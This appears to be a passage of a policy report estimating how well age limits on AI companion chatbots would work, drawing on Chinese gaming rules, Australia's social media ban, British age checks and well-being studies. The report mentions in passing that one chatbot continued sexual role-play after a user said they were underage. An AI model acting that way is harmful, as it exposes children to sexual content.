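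The survey also gives a rough idea of how well age checks work outside a laboratory. About 65 children said that a check had got their age wrong and let them keep an account, while about 156 said that a platform had closed one because of the limit. If these were separate children and every closure followed a check, the checks misjudged about three in ten of them. Neither assumption is exactly true, because a child can lose one account and keep another, and platforms closed some accounts based on the age a child had declared. Still, assuming that real checks catch 90% of minors would be risky.

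Some of the children's time went to other services. The share who used messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. More children used Pinterest, which the limit did not cover. Downloads of alternative apps had jumped when the limit began, without a matching rise in use, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. How often children used AI chatbots did not change significantly. This is weak evidence about substitution, since the limit had taken few children off social media.

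eSafety responded by opening investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in March 2026. In June the government said it was considering a stronger law. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October eSafety was preparing to sue the four companies that own these platforms. The limit was only three months old when eSafety surveyed the children, and stricter enforcement could change the results, as it did for Chinese games between 2007 and 2021.

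### Britain's age checks

Since July 2025, British law has required services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to use highly effective age checks to stop children from seeing it. Ofcom gathered data from 32 services, which completed over 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. This suggests companies can introduce age checks quickly when a regulator requires them, even without a national identity register.

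Many adults probably also failed the checks. On average, only 58% of users who completed a check on these services passed as adults. Some of the rest were children, but others must have been adults below the challenge age or people the software misjudged. Ofcom could not determine how many of them later passed another check. Few services kept good records of mistakes, and only six provided figures on successful appeals.

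The checks seem to have reduced children's access to the sites that adopted them. The number of visitors to Pornhub fell by 31% between July and August 2025, The Independent reported, though most of those who left were presumably adults. Ofcom tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that those who visited pornography sites with age checks often spent little time there. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had introduced checks and another ten had blocked British users.

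But almost half of the pornography sites the children visited had no checks, and search engines helped them find these sites. Large sites were far more likely to check ages than small ones. Some of the sites without checks gained visitors, while many that complied lost traffic and advertising revenue. China has the same problem with small game companies. A child looking for an AI boyfriend could likewise move from Character.AI to a smaller app without age checks, and the company that complied would lose users.

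Fewer people than critics expected kept using VPNs to avoid the checks. Daily VPN use in Britain more than doubled, from about 650,000 people to over 1.4 million in mid-August 2025, then fell to about 900,000. These figures include adults who did not want to prove their age. A quarter of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN for any reason in the previous six months, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, but only 5% told Ofcom they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. As in the Chinese surveys, children may underreport breaking the rules.

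The checks made less difference on social media. Before the duties began, 70% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, and a few months afterwards 73% did. A pornography site can block children entirely, but a social media service has to recognise both the child and the harmful post, and a mistake about either lets the child see the post. A companion chatbot in minor mode is more like social media, because the company has to control what the chatbot writes as well as identify the child.

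In December 2025, around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds still spent time on dating services that had age checks. Older teenagers are hard to screen out because a 17-year-old looks much like an 18-year-old. Some of these services have since added challenge ages and liveness detection. Companion apps that admit only adults will have the same difficulty with their oldest underage users.

### Free speech

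Two challenges to Australia's limit on children's use of social media reached its High Court in November 2026. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues that the law deprives young people of the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). Reddit, the other challenger, also objects on privacy grounds. The government described the limit as a modest step to reduce harm (Reuters, 2026, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*) and as necessary to protect developing brains (Associated Press, 2026, *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed*).

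A ban on AI companions would take less political speech from children, since few of them discuss politics with companions. The argument is stronger for general-purpose assistants, which many children use to learn about the world. New York's law lets minors keep using assistants but forbids the software to give them personal opinions. A company may find it simpler to exclude minors altogether, as some Chinese game companies did. The Business Council warned that the earlier draft would effectively shut minors out of educational and research tools.

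American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In the lawsuit over the Florida teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to treat them as protected at that stage, and the parties settled before a final ruling. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. States can cite that decision in defence of age checks on sexual role-play. It is weaker support for age checks on a chatbot that only offers friendship, because the case concerned material that states may already keep from children.

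### Privacy

Ambrose opposes age checks for all users because they force adults to hand over personal information to protect a minority of users. In the worked example, a company that asked everyone for an identity document would collect 1,000 documents to find 100 minors. If it first inferred users' ages, it would ask only 135 people for further proof, but it would have to analyse the behaviour, and perhaps the conversations, of all 1,000. People who confide in a chatbot might object more to that than to showing a driving licence once.

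In New York, a company must delete the information after an age check, may not use it for anything else, and must offer a way to prove age without government documents. By contrast, the Chinese state keeps a record of each player's log-ins to games. Deletion reduces the damage from a leak but does not remove the risk, because the company or its contractor still handles the document or face scan for a short time, and users cannot easily confirm that the data has been deleted.

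Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts inferring users' ages as a way to find under-13s who have got past a robust age check, but not as a way to make up for a weak or missing one. That objection would apply to a companion app that asks only for a birthday and then looks for signs in users' messages that they are children.

Ambrose's child flag would collect the least information, and parents would need to set it only once per device. But it protects only children whose parents switch it on, so it would miss teenagers who set up their own devices. It also does nothing when a child uses an adult's phone, as many Chinese children do. It might still work well for younger children whose parents want the limit, without requiring adults to prove their age. Companies could combine it with face estimation for romantic or sexual features.

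## How companion chatbots differ from online games

Most differences between companion chatbots and online games make a limit on chatbots harder to enforce. A child can turn an ordinary assistant into a companion by confiding in it, and the harm seems to depend less on hours of use than the gaming rules assume. The main difference that could help enforcement is that a chatbot company has its users' own words, which may reveal a child using an adult's account.

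### Licensed games and improvised companions

China's press regulator can list every game it has licensed, because it approves each title before release, but nobody could make a similar list of companions. Character.AI alone hosts more than 10 million user-created characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of Google's app store that found 152 apps people could use for companionship, 79 of them with at least a million downloads.

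Most people who turn to AI for company use a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) and found that about a third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% had used an AI designed as a companion.

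Assistants also reach far more minors than companion platforms. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, 59% had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. The shares were higher in *I am here for you* (2025), where 94% of adolescents had tried an assistant and 58% had tried a companion platform. That sample was probably unusually keen on AI, since 52% of the parents had used a companion platform too.

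Companion apps seem to attract the children who are most attached to chatbots. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), 62% of teenagers' Reddit posts that named an AI platform named Character.AI. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on chatbots, draws on 2,254 posts from the main Character.AI forum and 545 from the ChatGPT forum. People post about what matters to them, so these counts are weak evidence of how many children use each service. A limit on companion apps alone would therefore reach many of the most attached children but miss most of the personal conversations.

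People use even a companion app in different ways. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with its chatbots. Of those still using chatbots a year later, about 42% described a supportive companion, and about 41% described a tool, an assistant or a system.

Regulators could apply the rules to conversations instead of products. Singer and Sheehan describe a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards. A conversation would count as emotional interaction, and the rules would apply, if it met two of three criteria: the AI is recognising the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. This would cover an assistant while a child was confiding in it, but not while it was helping with homework. However, a language model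 may respond to emotions without any separate recognition feature that an inspector could find, so officials would depend on companies to apply the test honestly, whereas with games they only have to check whether a title is on the list.

### Small sites and home computers

Companion chatbots are also harder to remove from the market. China's 2026 Measures rely partly on app stores to keep out services that break the rules. Do and colleagues report that users could still reach the companion app SpicyChat through a website after it disappeared from Apple's App Store. But small sites often rent their models from larger companies, which regulators can also pressure. The companion site Janitor AI, for example, lost access to one model because of its supplier's terms.

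Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, because its developer publishes the trained model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. A site that runs such a model has no supplier that could cut off its access to the model. When someone runs one at home, there is no company to check the user's age or keep records.

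Some people already use open models for role-play. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) counts 42 passages about role-play, 24 of them favourable, in discussions on a Reddit forum for people who run these models. In another 26 passages, users argued that developers should not censor models. The study does not show how many of these users were minors. Running a good model at home takes a powerful computer and some technical skill, so small websites are probably the more common way for children to get around limits at present.

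A companion chatbot that runs on a home computer is most like an offline game, which the 2021 rule does not cover. But a child who switches to offline games loses the other players, while a companion on a home computer can still hold the same kind of conversation. Children switching to software that the limits don't cover could therefore become a bigger problem for chatbots as home computers improve.

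### What users' words reveal about their age

A game company can see when and how someone plays. A chatbot company also has everything the user writes, and children often mention teachers, exams or curfews even when they don't give their age.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how well software can use such clues. They generated 8,328 conversations in Chinese about personal problems or studying. In the 1,665 test conversations, no speaker stated an age or school stage. To make the adults hard to tell from children, they included university students and people preparing for professional exams.

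Their system looks for clues to age and checks that each one is about the speaker and not, for example, the speaker's son. It must also quote the words that support its conclusion. It caught 90% of the minors and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. The researchers also gave 40 conversations, most of them chosen to be difficult, to 50 adult readers, who judged 73% correctly. On the borderline cases the readers scored 55%, hardly better than guessing.

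Half the speakers in the test were minors, so on an app with fewer minors, a larger share of the people flagged would be adults. Real children would also be harder to detect than the invented ones in the test, because some would avoid mentioning school. The researchers advise against using the result alone for decisions with serious consequences, and recommend human review and a way to appeal.

When the system finds too little evidence, it classes the speaker as an adult, but the researchers stress that this does not verify adulthood. The method would therefore be a poor fit for New York's second law, which requires companies to determine that a user is an adult. It is more useful as an additional check on accounts that have already passed an identity check.

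Gaming limits are weakest when a child registers as an adult relative, because the child's play gives the company few clues to their age. On a companion app, the child's conversations would keep providing clues. Detecting minors is therefore the one part of enforcement where companion companies have a clear advantage over game companies. However, they would also have to analyse adults' private conversations, and they would lose paying users by identifying more minors.

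### No teammates to lose

A limit on games partly reinforces itself because many people play with friends. In both the phone records of university students and the survey of boarding schools, older students seemed to play less once their younger friends had to log out. Even a boy who plays on his mother's account has less reason to play once his teammates are offline.

If a limit removed half of a companion chatbot's underage users, the other half would find it as attractive as before because, unlike players of an online game, they don't need each other. Companion limits therefore can't be expected to produce the extra reduction in use that gaming limits seem to have produced, and minors have more to gain from evading them.

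Companion use is also easier to hide from parents. In *What Parents Can See*, parents on Reddit mentioned general-purpose assistants about as often as teenagers did, but companion platforms only about half as often. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, while only about half of parents thought their child did. This is a problem for the 2026 Measures, which rely on parents to consent for children under 14 and choose the settings in minor mode.

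A child who gives up a companion does not lose touch with friends who still use one. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users again after a year, about a quarter had stopped using it, although the most intensive users were more likely to continue.

In one experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week. But the researchers paid bonuses for regular use, so the similar rates do not show whether a companion is harder to give up than a game. Word games are also much milder than *Honor of Kings*, and the participants had not sought out a companion themselves.

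### Hours, content and dependence

China's gaming rules treat time spent playing as the harm, so a company can enforce them by tracking hours. Laws on companion chatbots mainly target sexual role-play, manipulation and dependence, so companies have to judge what the chatbot writes. That is much harder, and reporters have been able to start romances with chatbots in the modes Chinese apps provide for minors. The best recent studies nevertheless suggest that these harms are a better target for lawmakers than hours of use.

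Four experiments are the most informative. One is by Kirk and colleagues and another by Guingrich and Graziano. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes the third, a month-long trial. In the fourth, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid people to stop using AI (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026).

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied | Main result |
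|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, 4 weeks | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship | More attachment, no gain in well-being |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No difference in loneliness or social health |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | 981 people, 4 weeks | Text or voice, and the topic of conversation | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent |
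| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for 1 day | Less loneliness, more contact in person |

The third result, which Do and colleagues summarise, seems to support a limit on hours. But the researchers did not assign the hours at random, so lonely people may have chosen to chat for longer.

Kirk and colleagues altered an open-weight model so that some versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a relationship, while others were cold and formal. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. In the first conversation, they rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four. But people who talked to the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month.

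About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot, one more showed this pattern than if the same people had discussed politics with a cold one. None of the participants needed to chat for more than 50 minutes a week, so a cap of three hours a week, like the one for games, would not have prevented this pattern.

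A regulator could check a chatbot's design without knowing who uses it. The same researchers gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another AI score how relationship-seeking each reply was. Newer models scored higher. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the typical 2025 model was fairly close to that level. Officials could run a similar test on any chatbot they can access, including assistants. That would be easier than identifying every user who is a minor.

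Zhao and colleagues studied people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the conversations they collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers blocked more than 30 assistants and paid participants $40 a week to stay off AI. After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. This small effect remained two weeks after people could use AI again. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. Mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

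The benefit was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but no larger for people who had used ChatGPT more each day. If the same holds for teenagers, some of the loneliness comes from asking an assistant things they might have asked a friend, and limits on companion chatbots would not affect that loneliness.

Surveys of ordinary use also suggest that why people use chatbots matters more than how long they use them. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher well-being, but those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. The link was weak,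 and unhappy people may have been more likely to keep using the app.

Companions can also relieve loneliness for a while. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which they did so more than watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better than texting with a chatbot. Many young Chinese gamers replaced their games with short video. If lonely teenagers did the same with their companions, they could end up worse off.

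None of these experiments focused on minors, whose attachments may form differently. The evidence on teenagers comes mostly from surveys and their own accounts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that emotional support was the main reason teenagers gave for starting to use Character.AI, especially among those with several mental health problems. One called the chatbot "my free therapist, my friend, my partner". The adolescents in *I am here for you* were more likely than their parents to prefer a chatbot that talked like a friend. Both findings suggest that minors could be more at risk than the adults in the experiments, but they do not measure by how much.

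### What happens when a companion disappears

A teenager who loses an AI companion may never get it back, whereas a gamer logged out on Sunday can play again on Friday. Many adults have grieved the loss of an AI companion.

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. *AI Gossip* (2025) attributes the removal to concerns that children might be exposed to the content, but adults lost the feature too. The share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum then rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). The company later restored some of the role-play for paying users.

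The same thing happened with a general-purpose assistant in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and the backlash led OpenAI to restore it temporarily for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, notes that people often experience such a change as a bereavement.

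To look for a general pattern, Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or withdrew a companion, half for safety or regulatory reasons. For the 19 cases with enough data, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify the language of each post, and three unrelated forums to help separate the effect of each change from general trends.

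After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 12%, although the plausible range ran from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. That increase was larger when the company had removed something that sustained the relationship, such as the character itself or the ability to role-play.

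Practical help also seemed to matter. Companies sometimes let users export their conversations or keep the old version for a while, but in 22 of the 30 cases they offered no such help. The odds of lonely language rose about 49% more in those cases. That gap then narrowed at a rate that would close it in about ten days. The study found no comparable fading of suicidal language.

These figures describe forums, not individual patients. The researchers included most cases only if users had complained, which favours the painful ones. Software may also mistake talk of a chatbot's "death" for suicidal language. Changes aimed at vulnerable groups, such as Character.AI's ban on under-18s, did not produce clearly worse reactions, but there were few such changes, and many of the posters may have been adults unaffected by the ban.

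The clearest case involving young children is Moxie, a talking robot for five- to ten-year-olds. When its maker ran out of money in 2024, videos of children crying over it appeared online. The company helped develop a version that could run without its servers.

These losses don't necessarily contradict the finding that people felt less lonely after two weeks without AI, because the people in that experiment had agreed to stop, knew when they could start again and had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. None of this is true of a teenager who loses a companion because of a new age check.

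An abrupt cut-off is therefore riskier for users of companions than for gamers. China's press regulator announced the 2021 rule two days before it took effect, and researchers found only weak signs that players became less happy. Warning companion users seems to help. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people who knew in advance that an AI interaction would end felt less loss, especially if they were strongly attached. Character.AI and ByteDance gave users some time to prepare.

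Users who lose a companion also look for a replacement. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023 after about a week's notice, many of the 58 users in one study tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Teenagers attached to a companion would probably do the same or borrow an adult's identity, and a month's warning gives them time to do so. A regulator could reduce this problem by closing companion features to new underage users at once and phasing them out more slowly for existing ones. Companies would then have to identify minors among their existing users before cutting anyone off, and some of those minors would stop mentioning school to avoid being identified.

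## Estimating how much a limit would reduce use

With identity checks like those for Chinese games, a limit on companion chatbots might stop about 44% of the use it forbids. Age estimation might stop about 18%, and asking users to type in their birthday about 8%. Each figure is the product of four numbers, most of which are guesses. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which guesses matter most and for making predictions that later surveys could prove wrong.

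### The formula

Of the hours of use that a rule forbids, the share that stops is:

R = c × d × (1 − v) × (1 − s)

- c is the share of forbidden hours that minors spend on services that enforce the rule.
- d is the share of those hours that comes from users whom the company recognises as minors.
- v is the share of the remaining hours that continues through evasion.
- s is the share of the stopped hours that moves to a close substitute.

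Each rule forbids a different part of minors' use. China's gaming limits forbid all play outside the permitted evening slots, and Character.AI forbids all open-ended chats with under-18s. China's 2026 Measures forbid minors only conversations with a virtual partner or relative.

Suppose minors spend 100 forbidden hours on companion chatbots in a country with identity checks. If c is 0.7, they spend 70 of those hours on services that enforce the rule. Companies recognise the users as minors for 66.5 of the 70. Minors evade the limit for about 10 of those hours, so 56.5 stop. They spend about 13 of the 56.5 on a similar service instead, which leaves a net reduction of 43.5 hours.

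| Input | Identity checks | Age estimation | Typed birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, enforcing services | 0.7 (assumed) | 0.6 (assumed) | 0.6 (assumed) |
| d, recognised minors | 0.95 (assumed) | 0.7 (assumed) | 0.3 (assumed) |
| v, evasion | 0.15 (measured for games) | 0.3 (assumed) | 0.3 (assumed) |
| s, substitution | 0.23 (measured for games) | 0.4 (assumed) | 0.4 (assumed) |
| R, share that stops | 44% | 18% | 8% |

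The two measured inputs to the estimate come from Zhou and colleagues' survey of 430 keen Chinese gamers, in which 15% evaded the limits and 23% turned to games without limits. These percentages are shares of children, not of hours, and nobody has measured either one for companion chatbots.

A child who signs up with a parent's identity card counts under v, not d, even though the company never identifies the user as a child. Counting that child under both would make the limit look weaker than it is. A child who lies about a birthday counts under d, because the lie defeats the check itself.

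### Replacing the guesses

In the Chinese survey, children who evaded the 2021 rule had played more than the others before it took effect, and they accounted for about 19% of all playing time. With v set to that share, 0.19, identity checks would stop 41% of forbidden use.

Later surveys of evasion change the estimate much more. With the 46.5% evasion rate that China's game publishing association reported for 2023, the estimated reduction in use falls to 27%. With the 77% rate from Tong Bicheng's survey of minors, it falls to 12%. Companion users may evade limits more than gamers did, because a user recognised as a minor can lose their companion altogether.

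The guess that 70% of forbidden hours are on enforcing services is more plausible for games than for companion chatbots. Tencent, which screens its players closely, dominates the Chinese games market. But only two of the eight companion apps that 羊城派 tested asked for an identity number. If those two apps had a quarter of the forbidden hours, c would be 0.25 and the limit would stop about 16% of those hours. Even 16% may be too high, because reporters could still start romances in some apps' minor modes.

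The best evidence on age estimation comes from Australia's limit on social media accounts. SBS reported that in eSafety's survey of parents, about seven in ten children who had previously used social media still had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok. About half still had one on YouTube. The limit therefore reached about 30% of these children on the first four platforms, while the table's inputs for recognition and evasion imply 49%. Using 30% lowers the estimate for age estimation from 18% to 11%, but using the YouTube figure leaves it at 18%.

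Some of these failures had little to do with the accuracy of the software. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that messages on some platforms encouraged children who had already declared an age under 16 to take an age check, so an honest child could gain access if the software made a mistake. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study based on interviews with Australian children about the checks, describes one child who believed that TikTok had their real age but who had not been affected at all.

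Other findings also suggest that the limit initially affected only a minority of children. In eSafety's survey three months after it began, 65.4% of children believed it had not affected them. A British study found that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media at that point, according to South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026). The 85% figure is a poor test of the formula because children can legally watch some platforms without an account.

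There is no comparable measurement for typed birthdays on companion apps. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes Character.AI's age restrictions as easy to get past with a false age, but the evidence that young people did this is anecdotal. If companies recognised between 10% and 60% of minors by their typed birthdays, the limit would stop between 3% and 15% of forbidden use.

### Which input matters most

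In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others keep their original values. Each range runs from the least to the most favourable value that seems plausible.

| Input | Identity checks: range | Share that stops | Age estimation: range | Share that stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.25 to 0.9 | 16% to 56% | 0.3 to 0.8 | 9% to 24% |
| d | 0.85 to 0.99 | 39% to 45% | 0.45 to 0.9 | 11% to 23% |
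| v | 0.77 to 0.15 | 12% to 44% | 0.5 to 0.1 | 13% to 23% |
| s | 0.6 to 0.1 | 23% to 51% | 0.8 to 0.2 | 6% to 24% |

With identity checks, the estimated reduction in use depends mostly on how many services enforce the rule and how many children borrow an identity. Recognition is already so good that improving it hardly helps. With age estimation, the reduction depends most on substitution. Its upper value of 0.8 is plausible because a child can have much the same conversation with a general-purpose assistant, as many Australian children already do.

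Identity checks explain only a small part of the gap between 44% and 18%. If a country with age estimation switched to identity checks and nothing else changed, d would rise from 0.7 to 0.95 and the share that stops from 18% to 24%. The rest comes from the guesses that Chinese companies enforce more and that Chinese children evade and substitute less.

Better recognition would probably also cause more evasion, because children have no reason to borrow an identity if nobody checks theirs. If stricter checks raised v from 0.3 to 0.5, the country in this example would end up at 17%, slightly worse than before. A government that copied only China's identity check could collect far more personal data for almost no benefit.

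### When a company withdraws

The formula applies when a company keeps its product and screens its users. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba instead removed companions from their main chatbots for everyone, so recognition and evasion no longer matter there.

Suppose that, in the age estimation case, half of the 60 hours on enforcing services were spent on chatbots that withdrew. All 30 of those hours would stop, along with about 15 of the 30 on the services that check ages. If 40% of the stopped hours moved elsewhere, use would fall by 27%. But withdrawal also pushes the most attached users to look for a replacement. If 70% of the stopped hours moved, use would fall by only 13%, less than it would from age checks with the original inputs.

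Some minors leave without being recognised. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes a user who stopped using a platform when it asked for a face check, because they feared being hacked or identified. The formula would miss that reduction. Another user told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, and it continued with sexual language even though the company had the information it needed to act.

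A limit may also change what children believe about their peers. The share of Australian children who agreed that most kids their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the limit to 74.0% three months later. If fewer children think everyone has an account, fewer may want one, and the effect of the limit could grow. This probably matters less for companion chatbots, because children can use them without their friends.

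### Comparing the formula with the gaming record

In one survey, about 85% of keen players reported complying with the 2021 rule. In another, Wang found that the share of high-school minors who played any games fell by only about a fifth. The formula's 44% lies between these figures, but all three measure different things.

The 85% is only one of the formula's four factors, 1 − v. A child who never borrows or rents an identity may still play an unrestricted game or use a service that ignores the rule.

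The fall of a fifth understates the effect on hours because minors are still allowed to play at weekends. A boy who gives up four evenings of *Honor of Kings* but still plays for an hour on Saturday counts as a player. Wang's working paper also suggests that the fixed slot concentrated play into sessions with friends. The share of minors who play every day is a better guide because online play is forbidden on most days. That share fell by 33% to 38%, somewhat less than the formula's 44%.

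The 2021 rule also tightened existing limits. Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, points out that children who played for more than two hours a day before September 2021 were already breaking the 2019 rule. Xiao calls them "counterplayers" and warns against generalising from them. Many must have been using adults' accounts or services that did not enforce the limit. But about three-quarters of the sample felt restricted after the 2021 rule, so it reached many children whom the 2019 rule had failed to stop. Wang's results also show the effect of tightening a limit, not introducing one.

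The closest check in hours is the larger survey by Zhou and colleagues, in which pupils' average playing time fell from about seven hours a week to five. The rule allows three hours, so the average pupil was about four hours over the limit and cut just under two, or 48% of the excess. The true share is probably lower, because some pupils already played for less than three hours, so the others were more than four hours over on average.

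If 44% of the four excess hours stopped, total play would fall by about 25%. This is within the range of a fifth to a third that the gaming surveys suggest for the first year, but it only weakly confirms the formula because two of the inputs come from the same group of pupils. The formula is also consistent with Zendle and colleagues' finding that heavy play did not fall, since a 25% cut in minors' play would hardly show in data that mixes minors with adults.

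### Predictions and what would refute them

The percentages in brackets are judgements of how likely each prediction is to come true. The formula does not produce them.

1. Large Chinese companies will stay out of the market for minors' companions. Through 31 December 2027, Doubao, Qianwen and Yuanbao will not again let recognised minors create characters with a lasting identity (85%). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) described the July withdrawals as a suspension, so a return is possible. If any of the three restored the feature for minors, the prediction would be wrong. A return for adults only would not count.

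2. New York's second law will lead at least one company to shut minors out. By 31 December 2027, a company whose chatbot has more than a million monthly users will announce that it is closing the service to New Yorkers under 18, instead of offering them a version without the twelve banned features (65%). The absence of any such announcement would refute this, and would suggest that companies find restricted versions cheaper than the formula's withdrawal case assumes.

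3. Most Chinese companion apps will still let users start without an identity check. The next test of at least eight apps that a newspaper or consumer council publishes in the second half of 2027 will find that fewer than half demand an identity number before the first conversation (60%). If half or more did, c would be much higher than 0.25, and the 44% estimate would become more realistic for China.

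4. Borrowed adult identities will be more common among companion users than they first seemed among gamers. By the end of 2028, an anonymous survey of minors on Chinese apps that check identity will find at least 30% using an adult's identity (70%). A rate below 15% would refute this, provided that the researchers did not recruit through teachers or parents, whom children might not want to tell. It would also mean that the threat of losing a companion does not drive evasion as strongly as expected.

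5. Evasion will rise in Australia as platforms check more children. eSafety plans to survey families again in November and December 2027, and its evaluation also includes phone-tracking data. Among children who still have accounts, the share whom platforms never asked about their age will have fallen from 50.2% to below 35%, and more children will report using a parent's help, a VPN or another trick (65%). If the first share fell that far and none of these methods became more common, stricter checks would be more effective than the formula suggests. If platforms still did not ask most children, the prediction about enforcement would fail and the one about evasion would remain untested.

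6. Personal conversations will continue on general-purpose assistants. In the next national Australian survey that separates assistants from companions, at least 39% of children will have used an assistant for personal or social purposes, the same share as in early 2026 (85%). A fall of a quarter or more in both kinds of use would refute the idea that a limit on companions mainly moves conversations elsewhere. A rise would be weaker evidence for it, because children's use of AI is growing anyway.

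7. No limit will stop most of the use it forbids. By the end of 2029, no study that compares minors with slightly older users will find that a limit on companion chatbots cut forbidden use by more than half, once it counts the use that moved to assistants and other apps (80%). Peking University's household survey could support such a study if it asks about AI. A larger fall would mean that at least one of the formula's inputs is badly wrong. For a country that relies on typed birthdays, a fall of more than 25% would be enough, since the other inputs allow no more than that even if every child tells the truth.
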